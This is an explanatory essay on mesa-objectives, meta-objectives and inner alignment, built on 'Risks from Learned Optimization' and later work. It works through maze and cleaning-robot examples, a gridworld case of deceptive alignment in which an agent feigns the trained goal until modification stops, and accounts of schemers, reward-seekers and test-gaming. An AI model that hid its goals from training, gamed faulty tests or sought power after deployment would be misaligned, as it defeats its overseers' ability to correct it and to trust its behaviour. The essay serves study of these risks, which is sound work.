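# Mesa-objectives and meta-objectives: how learned goals relate to the processes that produce them

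## The levels of objective: what selects, what is learned, and what shapes the selection

A mesa-objective is a goal that a machine-learning system acquires in training and then uses in its own search for what to do. It can differ from the training objective, the criterion by which the training process judged the system. A meta-objective is the criterion of an outer process that shapes the training itself. These distinctions matter in AI safety because programmers specify only some of these goals. They can write a loss function (a formula that scores a model's errors) or a reward and measure how well a model scores, but they have to infer the model's own goal, if it has one.

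Most of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which coined the "mesa" terms. Writers still use them in much the same sense. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), for instance, applies them to language models, which might acquire objectives of their own while being trained only to predict the next word.

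### Optimized and optimizing

Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to distinguish a purpose from a goal, which people conflate when they talk about what a thing is "for." The cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, because a designer searched through possible designs for one that would do this. But the cap has no goal, because it doesn't optimize for anything; nothing inside it compares options or scores a full bottle above an empty one.

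"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches through a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function represented explicitly inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. A planning program is also an optimizer. An image classifier generally is not, because although training reduced its error rate, the finished classifier runs no search of its own.

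So whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, however it behaves. This choice is contestable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", by contrast, ascribes goals to anything whose behaviour the ascription helps to predict. On the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, challenged Hubinger's focus on algorithms. Filan argued that gradient descent, the standard training method, selects mostly on behaviour, because it repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and that behaviour seems easier to reason about. Hubinger accepted the premise but replied that two models can behave identically throughout training while one runs a search and the other relies on rules of thumb, and that the two may behave very differently in a new situation. Predicting which one training will produce therefore requires reasoning about internals.

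A drawback of the definition is that nobody can establish that a network is an optimizer just by watching its behavior. Hubinger and colleagues also concede in a footnote that they are assuming search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and that search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The narrow definition still seems worth keeping, as long as nobody takes "not an optimizer" to mean "harmless".

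### Base and mesa

When training produces a network that runs a search, there are two optimizers. The base optimizer, usually some form of gradient descent, searches over systems and keeps those that score well on the base objective, another name for the training objective. The mesa-optimizer is the learned network, and the mesa-objective is the criterion it uses in its own search.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference between the base objective and the mesa-objective with a maze. An agent earns a reward of 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that learned to reach doors therefore earns the same reward in training as one that learned to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent walks to a blue door, while the second walks just as competently to a red object. The second agent is pseudo-aligned,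 meaning that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in all other situations.

The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained network, described in terms of the algorithm it runs, though it is commonly misread as a small agent inside the network. A trained model also need not have a mesa-objective, although people often assume that every model does. Gradient descent may well settle on a network of useful rules of thumb that does no search, and such a network has no mesa-objective. Asking what a model's mesa-objective is therefore requires first showing that it has one.

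Every system has a behavioural objective, the one its behaviour appears to optimize. The 2019 paper ties this idea to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. The behavioural objective is what a perfect version of the method would recover. Even the bottle cap has one, which assigns 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else, but it is uninformative because it only restates the cap's behaviour. A mesa-optimizer's behavioural objective is likely to be more informative, because the mesa-objective steers the system's output.

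But that definition depends heavily on the word "perfect". Hubinger and colleagues note that behaviour does not in general determine a unique reward function. An observer who only sees the maze agent among red doors has no grounds for choosing between "door" and "red". Mistakes are also hard to interpret. An agent that keeps walking into walls might be clumsy, or might have learned to value hitting them, and the observer has to assume something about its competence to tell which.

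### The level above

"Mesa" is a deliberate counterpart to "meta". The 2019 paper translates the Greek words as "below" and "above", though *mesa* is closer to "inside". A meta-optimizer, such as a program that tunes the gradient descent used to train a network, is a system whose task is to produce a good base optimizer. It optimizes because somebody gave it that task, whereas a mesa-optimizer can arise on any task where search helps.

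"Mesa" and "meta" are relative terms. Hubinger and colleagues consider a chain of AI services in which each one develops the next. A service in the middle is a meta-optimizer relative to the one below it and may also be a mesa-optimizer relative to the one above. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* suggests that a mesa-optimizer might itself create further nested optimizers, and that the objective could fail to carry over at each step.

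"Meta-objective" has no such settled meaning in writing on alignment. Its strict use comes from meta-learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to improve the learning algorithm itself. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, write it as one optimization wrapped around another:

$$\omega^{*} = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}^{meta}\left(\theta^{*(i)}(\omega),\, \omega,\, \mathcal{D}^{val\,(i)}\right)$$

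$$\text{where}\quad \theta^{*(i)}(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}^{task}\left(\theta,\, \omega,\, \mathcal{D}^{train\,(i)}\right)$$

In the second line, a learner adjusts its parameters θ to minimize the task loss on task *i*'s training data. How it learns depends on ω, which might stand for its starting weights, a setting of the training algorithm, or the parameters of the loss function. In the first line, an outer optimization chooses ω. It scores the models trained on all *M* tasks on validation data held back from that training, and looks for the ω that gives the best total. This outer score, $\mathcal{L}^{meta}$, is the meta-objective. The inner learner depends on ω but cannot change it while training.

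The strict sense requires an outer process that evaluates learning by its results. This excludes ordinary transfer learning, in which engineers train a network on one task and reuse its weights on another. Hospedales and colleagues say that transfer learning involves no meta-objective. The first stage of training doesn't score the weights by how well they would serve later learning.

Used loosely, "meta-objective" means any higher-level source of a learned goal. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes this idea without using the word. In its account, a slow "outer" loss, such as death, bankruptcy or reproductive fitness, trains and constrains a faster "inner" one. The picture is suggestive and covers firms, animals and neural networks, but a reader who sees "meta-objective" used this way cannot tell whether it means an explicit criterion, a selection pressure or whatever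 the designers had in mind. From here on, the word is used only in its strict sense, to mean the criterion of an outer process that shapes the learning process or reward from which a learner acquires its own objective.

Even so, the same criterion can correctly be given two names. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward from step to step. An outer loop of reinforcement learning (training by reward) sets the network's weights. The network can then learn within a new task by changing only its internal state, with the weights frozen. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* trains an agent of this type to maximize expected cumulative reward over episodes sampled from many environments. A meta-learning researcher would call that criterion the meta-objective. In the 2019 vocabulary of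 Hubinger and colleagues, it is the base objective, and the learner that runs inside the network is a candidate mesa-optimizer. They thought this line of research came closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other work at the time.

### A process and its objective

The levels of objective are not a hierarchy of agents, each trying to control the one below. Natural selection gave animals their appetites without wanting anything, and a reward-learning algorithm likewise adjusts weights without wanting reward. Hubinger and colleagues mostly treat the base optimizer as a plain algorithm. An earlier name for learned optimizers, "optimization daemons", encouraged people to picture agents at every level, and Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace it partly because of its anthropomorphic connotations.

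A generating process is whatever produces an objective or a value, whether or not the process has an objective itself. The term separates the question of what generated a goal from the question of what the generator was aiming at, which may have no answer. For example, the maze agent that heads for red things got its goal from reinforcement learning in a particular set of mazes, where the doors happened to be painted red. The training criterion was reaching doors. The paint has no objective, but without it the agent would not have learned to seek red. Someone who knew the training criterion perfectly but knew nothing about the paint would predict the wrong goal.

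The loose sense of "meta-objective" blurs exactly this, because it treats every source of a goal as though it were itself a goal.

### Inner and outer alignment

Inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and what the designers intend. For example, if the designers want an agent to find its way out of a building but reward it for reaching doors, half of which open onto cupboards, outer alignment fails no matter how faithfully the agent learns to seek doors.

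The use of "inner misalignment" has also drifted. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), some writers use it for any difference between the ideal solution to a training objective and the solution that training produces. By that definition, an image classifier that still mislabels a few photographs is inner-misaligned even if it has no mesa-objective. *Levels of goals and alignment* describes first-hand hearing people cite examples of inner misalignment, wondering how anyone had established that a mesa-optimizer was present, and finding out much later that those people were talking about something different. The narrow sense, which requires a mesa-optimizer, avoids this confusion but excludes many ordinary training failures.

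The table fills in the levels for the maze agent and for an invented variant of it that trains on a learned loss, a technique that Hospedales and colleagues survey. In this technique, a small neural network takes in quantities such as the agent's predictions and outputs a number, which the agent's training algorithm treats as the loss to reduce. An outer process adjusts the small network according to how well agents perform after training on it. Researchers have also pursued more ambitious versions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) set out to discover the rule that updates an agent's parameters, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of learning such algorithms.

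| Level | Ordinary maze agent | Maze agent trained on a learned loss |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-optimizer | None; programmers wrote the reward by hand | The outer process that adjusts the loss network |
| Meta-objective | None | Doors reached in held-back mazes by agents trained on that loss |
| Base optimizer | Reinforcement learning, adjusting the agent's weights | Gradient descent, adjusting the agent's weights |
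| Base objective | 1 for reaching a door, 0 otherwise | The learned loss, which no programmer wrote |
| Mesa-objective | None if the agent runs no search; otherwise perhaps "reach a door" or "reach something red" | None if the agent runs no search; otherwise possibly different from both the learned loss and the meta-objective |
| Behavioural objective | "Door" and "red" fit equally well until a door of another colour appears | The same ambiguity, if the held-back mazes also have only red doors |

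## How a training objective selects a learned objective

If the maze agent has a goal of its own, training arrived at it only in the course of looking for an agent that scores well. Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two objectives as one optimization inside another:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right)$$

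θ stands for the network's weights and π for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The first line describes training, which searches for the weights whose policy scores highest on the base objective. The second line describes the agent, which, given its weights, follows the policy that scores highest on its mesa-objective. Because the mesa-objective does not appear in the first line, it can affect the outcome of training only through the policy it leads to. Two sets of weights that encode different mesa-objectives but produce the same behavior in training therefore get the same score.

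The formula has the same nested structure as the one for meta-learning, but here the programmers write only the outer objective. The formula is also idealized, because real agents plan imperfectly and real training stops short of the best possible weights. Training also takes some account of a network's internals. For example, engineers often penalize large weights, but such penalties are far too coarse to separate one goal from another.

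### Goals that earn the same reward

In 1,000 training mazes with only red doors, the door-seeker and the red-seeker both score 1,000, and their scores would stay equal however many more mazes of the same kind were added. Hubinger and colleagues call this unidentifiability, meaning that the training environment does not contain enough information to single out one objective. They infer that when many objectives fit the training data, most agents that do well will be pseudo-aligned. This treats the objectives that fit as roughly equally likely, which no real training method guarantees.

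Now suppose that in 1% of the mazes the door is blue and a red ball sits in a different corner. The two agents then behave differently in only about 10 of every 1,000 episodes, so the door-seeker still earns 1,000 and the red-seeker earns about 990. Perfect training would select the door-seeker, but a training run that stops once an agent comes within 2% of the best possible score could produce either one.

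*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a general version of this for a true goal ("door") and a proxy goal that mostly calls for the same behaviour ("red"). A maze is "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still lose a substantial amount of true reward. If the share of distinguishing mazes in training is no larger than the shortfall from the best score that training allows, then training could return a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and does badly wherever distinguishing mazes are common. For example, if 90% of the mazes after deployment are distinguishing and a red-seeker loses more than half of the available reward in each, then it loses more than 45% of the available reward overall, despite having scored at least 99% in training. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and does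 not model which of the near-optimal policies a network is likely to learn.

The same paper proves that training an agent to minimise its worst-case regret rules the failure out. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a maze and the most it could have got. During training, an adversary picks the mazes in which the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent learns to reduce it. As long as the agent ignores doors, the adversary can present only mazes with blue doors and red balls, which raises the share of revealing mazes from 1% to 100%. An agent that comes close to the lowest possible worst-case regret also comes equally close to the best score on any mix of mazes. The guarantee holds only if the designers can generate the revealing mazes and the reward is reliable in them. Existing training methods only approximate the ideal adversary, and in grid-world experiments they reduced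 misgeneralisation without always preventing it.

Sometimes the environment contains the necessary information but training cannot use it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a room where a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends on the lamp. An agent that values button presses and an agent that values light will both press the button as often as they can. A careful observer could work out that the reward comes from the lamp, because it arrives ten seconds after the press. But training compares the agents only by their behaviour, which is the same. Attempts to infer human preferences from human behaviour face a similar shortage of evidence.

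### Longer objectives have more rivals

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered adversarial training and doubted that it would work well for complicated objectives. In their model, training reaches an objective more easily the fewer bits it takes to write down. To steer training past every objective shorter than the base objective, the designers need, for each one, a situation in which it disagrees with the base objective and the agent does better by following the base objective.

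If the base objective takes 20 bits to describe, up to 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 competing objectives could have shorter descriptions, counting the empty string. At 30 bits there could be more than a billion, and each further bit roughly doubles the number.

I would be wrong to read this as the number of tests, however, since one situation can eliminate a great many rivals at once.

A maze with a blue door and a red ball rules out "reach red things", "reach the nearest red thing" and every other goal that leads to the ball. If each new maze ruled out half of the remaining rivals, about 20 mazes would rule out all million. Such mazes are hard to find, because nobody has a list of the rivals, and the rivals that last longest almost always lead to the same behavior as the base objective. Many of the bit strings also don't encode anything an agent could pursue. So the doubling gives a reason to expect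 trouble with complicated objectives, but it doesn't measure how much training they would need.

### How a wrong goal can score well

Hubinger and colleagues assume that a learned objective can be compared with a training objective, which some writers deny. They divide pseudo-alignment into proxy, approximate and suboptimality alignment, and illustrate most of the cases with a cleaning robot.

In proxy alignment, a cleaning robot's goal is something that correlates with cleanliness in training. For example, it might value sweeping dusty floors. This makes floors clean, so the robot scores well, but if it finds a way to tip the dust back out, it will do so to sweep again. This is side-effect alignment, because the base objective improves as a side effect of the robot pursuing its own goal. In instrumental alignment, the robot improves the base objective as a means to its own goal. A robot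 that values having dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors as long as they are the easiest source of dust, but near a potted plant it may vacuum up the soil. In mixed cases, a third factor improves both objectives, and the robot pursues it to improve its own.

In approximate alignment, the network cannot represent the base objective exactly. Suppose the score weighs a hundred kinds of dirt differently and the network can store only a rough version of that weighting. The robot then has nearly the right goal, and the errors become visible when it encounters an unusual mixture of dirt. A larger network would reduce the error, but Hubinger and colleagues think it would also be more likely to become a mesa-optimizer.

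In suboptimality alignment, the learned goal is wrong, but a mistake makes up for it. The robot might have the goal of minimizing the amount of stuff that exists, and falsely believe that the dirt it vacuums up is gone for good. It cleans diligently until it learns otherwise. This can go wrong even if its surroundings stay the same, if the robot gets better at reasoning or runs long enough to think of a plan it had missed. Testing it in more rooms would not expose the problem while the false belief lasts.

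### Why training might settle on a proxy

Unidentifiability explains only why training can produce a proxy objective. Hubinger and colleagues give several arguments that training tends to produce one.

A base optimizer may select a proxy goal because it takes less computation to pursue than the base objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a child whose only goal is to spread its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Similarly, a base optimizer can do some of an agent's computation in advance by giving it a goal that is easy to act on and usually leads to a good score, which leaves the agent more computation for planning. Penalizing slow networks might discourage mesa-optimizers from arising, but for the same reason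 it would encourage proxies in any that did arise.

The pre-computation argument depends on a proxy having a fairly stable link to the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues expect complex environments to favour proxies, because there is more to calculate and there are more proxies to choose from. But variety also breaks that link, since an agent that trains on doors of every colour gains nothing from seeking red ones. The argument is therefore most persuasive where training is complex but the proxy stays linked to the base objective.

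Training may also select a different goal from the base objective because that goal is shorter to describe. Training tends to favour simple networks, and of the many goals that agree with the base objective on the training data, some are probably simpler than it is. For example, early humans had no evidence of DNA, so an innate desire to spread it would have required an innate model of genetics, whereas food and pain connect directly to the senses. This argument is plausible for complicated base objectives that leave little trace in the agent's input, but it is much weaker when the base objective is already short, such as "reach a door".

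The remaining argument is about the order in which a network acquires its parts. Gradient descent adjusts each weight given the current values of the others, so a new component helps only if the components it relies on are already there. A robot that pursues dust needs a model of how its actions affect dust. A robot that removes dust for the sake of cleanliness also needs a model linking dust to cleanliness. The dust-seeker should therefore appear first, and training may or may not correct it later. Hubinger and colleagues call this argument informal, and it assumes that the agent's computation divides into neat parts and that the network builds all of them from scratch. A language model trained on a great deal of text about what people want may begin reinforcement learning with many of the relevant parts in place.

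All three are theoretical arguments, and the 2019 paper describes itself as speculative. They rely on an analogy with evolution that Hubinger and colleagues themselves do not expect to hold up under close scrutiny. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training produced agents that pursued the proxy when mazes that distinguished it from the intended goal were rare. This result supports the point about missing information, but it doesn't show whether computation, length or the order of learning favored the proxy. Their theory deliberately excludes such tendencies.

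### Internalizing the base objective or modelling it

Hubinger and colleagues point out that even if training became so varied that an agent had to represent the base objective in full to do well, this would not determine the agent's goal. The agent might internalize the base objective, meaning that training changes the mesa-objective until the two agree. Or it might model the base objective, meaning that it learns what training rewards, as a fact about the world, while its own goal stays the same.

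"Risks from Learned Optimization" shows why the difference matters with an agent that starts in the bottom left corner of a 3×3 grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible. The agent's goal is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as it can. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in either of them, training permanently replaces its goal with A.

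If an agent that wants B goes there immediately, it reaches B once before training changes its goal. If it goes to A in both training episodes, training leaves its goal unchanged, and it can go to B in all three remaining episodes. The agent should therefore go to A until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. During training, the agent behaves exactly like one that has internalized the base objective.

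In the example, the agent is assumed to know all of these rules, but a real system would have to meet three demanding conditions. Its goal would have to extend across parameter updates, because an agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to give up B today for the sake of B later. It would have to know that it is under selection and roughly what it is being selected for. It would also have to expect the threat of modification to end at some point, or it would gain nothing by waiting, though it need not know exactly when. For example, if the grid agent can't tell which episode it is in, it gets no visits to B by always going to A, one by always going to B, and slightly more than one on average by choosing at random with suitable odds.

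Once such an agent always does what training rewards, training has little left to correct, because the agent's score depends on its policy, as in the formula. The agent's goal may then "crystallize", to use the 2019 paper's word, and stay fixed apart from random drift and any pressure towards simpler or faster networks.

An agent could also use a model of the base objective in a more benign way. Training might change the agent's goal so that it points to the model, roughly "pursue whatever training is selecting for", which Hubinger and colleagues call corrigible alignment. They worry that by the time an agent has a model good enough to point to, it may already be able to deceive, and deception would get the same score.

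"Risks from Learned Optimization" leaves open which outcome is likelier. A deceptive agent has to spend computation looking for its opportunity, which makes it less likely to be selected if training favours speed. But it can look up details of the base objective in its surroundings instead of storing them all in its weights, which makes it more likely to be selected if training favours short descriptions. The outcome may also depend heavily on whether the agent works out what training rewards before training corrects its goal.

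### Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges

In deceptive alignment, a goal survives training because of the behaviour it leads to. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen gives a more general account based on cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. For example, a pattern might make a robot more likely to grab trash when trash is in view. If grabbing trash earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the pattern. A pattern is "fit" to the extent that the actions it causes increase its influence over the AI's behaviour.

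Mallen draws this as a causal graph for a coding agent. The agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that judges the quality of answers. Actions lead to passed tests and a good score, and these lead to reward. Reward leads the training algorithm to strengthen whichever patterns were responsible. Those patterns then have influence after deployment, which leads to everything that the deployed AI goes on to bring about. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some particular point on the graph, and motivations aimed at quite different points can be equally fit:

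- **Fitness-seekers** aim at being selected, or at something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
- **Schemers** aim at something that comes after selection. A schemer might want as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and so want the power that deployment would bring.
- **Kludges** combine many narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together happen to produce high reward in training.

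If one of the tests is faulty and accepts only 5 as the answer to 2 + 2, an ideally fit agent of any of these types writes a program that returns 5. The fitness-seeker does it for the reward and the schemer does it to reach deployment, while the kludge may just have acquired a drive to pass tests.

Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges behave differently after deployment. A fitness-seeker will probably keep following whatever selection pressures remain, for instance by acting as though somebody might still be grading it. Schemers will tend to seek lasting power, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. A kludge's behavior depends on the motivations it combines. It may behave much as it did in training, pursue no particular goal, or in some cases take over if it gets the chance.

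Finer differences between motivations also affect which ones training selects. Developers could run an "honest test", in which they credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that seeks reward on the current task accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. An AI that seeks influence after deployment declines, to hide its motives. Such tests can therefore remove some bad motivations while favouring others that make an AI more likely to pass.

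"Motivation" is a looser term here than "mesa-objective". Mallen uses it to predict an AI's behaviour, without claiming that the network contains anything like a goal. Any behaviour can be redescribed as a bundle of such motivations, much as the bottle cap has a behavioural objective. A kludge may not be a mesa-optimizer. The looser definition makes the model easier to apply, but it leaves open what would physically distinguish a schemer from a kludge that behaves the same way.

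The graph also shows a problem that the red-door maze does not have. In the maze, an agent with the intended goal earns as much reward as one with the rival goal. A coding agent with the intended goal earns less than its rival, because an agent that wants to write correct programs refuses to return 5. When the reward is flawed, training selects against the goal the designers intended. They can repair the reward, or they can change the training instructions to ask for the rewarded behaviour, a technique called inoculation prompting.

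A learned objective that loses out in selection can still persist, because real training never optimizes behaviour completely. Mallen thinks that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some tricks that would have earned more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. He compares this to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on each hypothesis's prior plausibility as well as its fit with the evidence.

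Arguments about the prior plausibility of scheming conflict, and nobody has a reliable way to weigh them against one another. A great many long-term goals would lead an AI to scheme, so counting the possible goals favours scheming. Speed favours a collection of narrow habits, because a narrow habit takes less computation than reasoning about what training selects for. Simplicity might favour a single general motivation over a long list of narrow ones, but arguments from simplicity usually ignore the complexity of the machinery needed to act on the goal.

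In May 2026 Mallen warned that the model leaves out some of the most important influences. One is reflection, which may lead an AI to revise its motivations and which he thinks might turn out to be the dominant cause of what AIs want. Another is cultural evolution, the source of much human motivation. He expects AIs' motivations to change during deployment too, as their memory and communication with one another improve. The original account's graph of a single episode will also predict the result badly if early training closes off later possibilities, for example because penalties teach an AI never to try a certain trick again.

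### Two toy models of what wins

*Physics of RL* turns part of this account into equations, and asks when training should produce reward-seeking, meaning a habit of reasoning about what will earn reward and then acting on it. It sorts every attempt at a task into reward-seeking attempts and all others. The expected reward in one environment is then

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

where *p* is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, *s* is the average reward of such attempts, and ℓ is the average reward of the others. If *s* is larger than ℓ, training raises *p*. But the agent also gets better at each approach in proportion to how often it uses it. If *p* starts at 1%, the ordinary approach gets 99% of the practice. It may catch up before reward-seeking has spread, and once both approaches earn full marks, the pressure on *p* disappears. Reward-seeking wins in a single environment only if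 it starts with a sufficient advantage or improves fast enough to gain one.

Training on more varied environments favours reward-seeking if reward-seeking transfers between environments better than narrow skills do. It might, because working out what the grader rewards could help in every environment, while a trick for passing one kind of test helps only on that kind of test. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start of training, the more environments it needs to prevail over narrow skills. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the required number of environments by about the same factor.

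The post presents this as a hypothesis and lists its unrealistic assumptions, such as that getting better at one approach never helps with the other and that every attempt falls cleanly into one of two classes. A commenter observed that arithmetic generalizes well without being reward-seeking, so varied training might just as easily favour general skills. Still, the model suggests a qualification to the 2019 argument that complex environments encourage proxies. Variety could eliminate narrow proxies such as "red" but leave a broad one, reward, which is itself only a stand-in for what the designers intended.

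What happens when two motivations earn exactly the same reward? Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from an alignment research group, gives an answer for a simple learner. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the two motivations, and let *A* be the amount by which they outperform the learner's current average. Under idealized, continuous training,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = A\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

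As long as the learner sometimes uses a worse option, *A* is positive, so whichever motivation is more common at the start becomes even more common. This happens because training strengthens what the learner tries, and the learner tries the more common motivation more often.

Geodesic simulated a learner with an "aligned" and a "misaligned" way of thinking, which led to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Across three runs with different starting mixes of the two, the training success curves were indistinguishable, but only the run that began with more aligned thinking did well outside training. When the learner updated on small random samples, chance in the first few steps could determine which way of thinking prevailed if the two had started out equal.

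Starting with good behaviour gave less protection when a competing behaviour earned more reward. In another simulation, honest work earned an average reward of 0.8, because the learner could solve only 80% of the tasks, while cheating always earned 1. When cheating was rare at the start, the learner first took up honest work, but further training shifted it towards cheating. Geodesic cautions that these results do not prove that large language models behave the same way.

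In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence about reward-seeking in large models. They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set implied that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The other set reversed the preferences. The difference between the copies' coding styles measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's. In checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, this "grader gap" tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero.

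As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit flaws in its reward. The modified model's gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 result compares earlier and later stages of one run, rather than runs with more and fewer environments, so it doesn't test the hypothesis about variety. The method also counts a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal, so it cannot distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer.

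## Whether a learned objective can agree with a training objective

Inner alignment is agreement between a mesa-objective and a base objective. "Agreement" needs a definition because the two objectives score different kinds of things.

### Two functions with different domains

Let *F* be the set of systems that training searches over, such as all the networks that some setting of the weights would produce. Each system *f* turns a situation *x* into an output *f*(*x*). If one of these systems is a mesa-optimizer, let *Y* be the set of options it searches through when it decides what to do. Then

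$$O_{\text{base}} : F \to \mathbb{R} \qquad\qquad O_{\text{mesa}} : Y \to \mathbb{R}$$

For a program that plays Go, the base objective takes a whole program and returns a score such as its win rate. The mesa-objective takes a candidate move and returns a number for how promising it looks. The set of programs, *F*, and the set of moves, *Y*, have no members in common, so there is no input on which to compare the two objectives. Restricting the comparison to the training data doesn't help, because the data are board positions, which the base objective doesn't take as input either.

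This mismatch doesn't appear in the nested formula that Hubinger and colleagues use to relate the objectives, because both objectives in the formula score policies. But their verbal definition describes the mesa-objective as a criterion for selecting between possible outputs, and a real planner compares moves or plans, rarely complete policies. Hubinger later proposed that a mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if the best policy for its mesa-objective is "impact aligned" with the base objective. He had defined impact alignment only as not doing things that humans would judge to be bad, without specifying what it means to be aligned with a loss function.

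Full inner alignment is possible in some cases, even when the learned objective and the base objective score different kinds of things. For example, an agent in a world with three states might keep a table estimating, for each action in each state, how much reward will follow in the long run. The table scores actions, while the base objective scores policies. But if the agent explores thoroughly and trains until its estimates are correct, always taking the action with the highest entry for the current state gives the policy with the highest expected reward. In that sense, the two objectives agree. The mismatch does mean that somebody has to specify how to translate between the objectives, and it's much less obvious how to do that for a large network.

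### Two translations

One way to compare objectives with different domains is to express each as a utility function, which assigns a number to every state of the world. For example, one robot might have the objective of turning the world into paperclips, and another of turning it into staples. Each uses its preferences only to choose among its own actions, so their objectives have different domains too, but they clearly conflict. An observer can express the conflict by giving each robot a utility function and comparing the two. For the maze agent, the training reward becomes a function that gives 1 to states in which the agent has reached a door. A red-seeker's mesa-objective becomes one that gives 1 to states in which it has reached something red.

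An observer can check whether a mesa-objective agrees with the base objective only if both are about states of the world and the observer can describe those states in common terms. A mesa-objective scores whatever the network represents, which may not match any human concept. A network without much of a world model may score only its own actions, regardless of their consequences. Some base objectives aren't about states of the world either. The loss that trains a language model scores the probabilities it gives to the next word, so turning that loss into a preference about the world requires a further choice.

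The other translation goes through outputs. It writes the base objective as an average over tasks, and the system's output as the result of its internal search:

$$O_{\text{base}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[u_x(f(x))\right] \qquad\quad f(x) = g\left(\arg\max_{y \in Y} m_x(y)\right)$$

*D* is a distribution of tasks, and $u_x$ scores outputs on task *x*. $m_x$ is the mesa-objective as the system applies it to that task, and *g* turns the option the system picks into an output. An observer can give each output the highest $m_x$ score of any option that leads to it. This makes the mesa-objective a function on outputs, so the observer can compare it with $u_x$ one task at a time.

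The first equation assumes that the base objective is an average of scores for single outputs. Most training losses fit this, but a penalty on large weights does not, because it depends on the network's weights, not on its outputs. The second equation assumes that the system searches perfectly, and using it requires finding *g* and $m_x$ inside the network.

The observer also has to decide what counts as agreement. Requiring identical numbers would be too strict, since doubling every score in $m_x$ does not change what the agent does. Requiring only the same top choice may be too lax. Suppose the base objective gives 1 to using the door and 0 to everything else, while the mesa-objective gives 10 to using the door, 9 to breaking a window and 0 to waiting. Both rank the door first, but if the door is locked, the mesa-objective ranks breaking a window above waiting, while the base objective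 scores them equally.

Whatever the standard, whether the objectives agree depends on *D*. A red-seeker's top choice matches the base objective in every maze with a red door. If 30% of mazes instead have a blue door and a red ball elsewhere, it matches only in the other 70%. Agreement on every conceivable task would require $u_x$ to have a value on tasks that never came up in training. A written rule such as "1 for reaching a door" supplies those values, but human ratings of a chatbot's answers exist only for the answers somebody rated.

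### Reward as a multiplier

Both translations treat reward as a statement about which outcomes are better, and there are reasons to doubt that it is one. Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), an informal account of the mesa-optimization work by one of its originators, applies the distinction between a thing's purpose and its goal to reward. Evolution selected humans for replication, but if people cared about replication itself, Mikulik observes, donating sperm and eggs would be far more common. Likewise, a standard reinforcement-learning policy chooses each action without using the reward, which the training algorithm uses afterwards to adjust the policy. Mikulik infers that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. At best, the policy contains an accurate representation of the reward.

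People pursue things they will never observe, such as a good reputation after their death, because they can represent those things. So the argument shows that a system must represent its goal internally, but it does not settle whether that goal could be reward.

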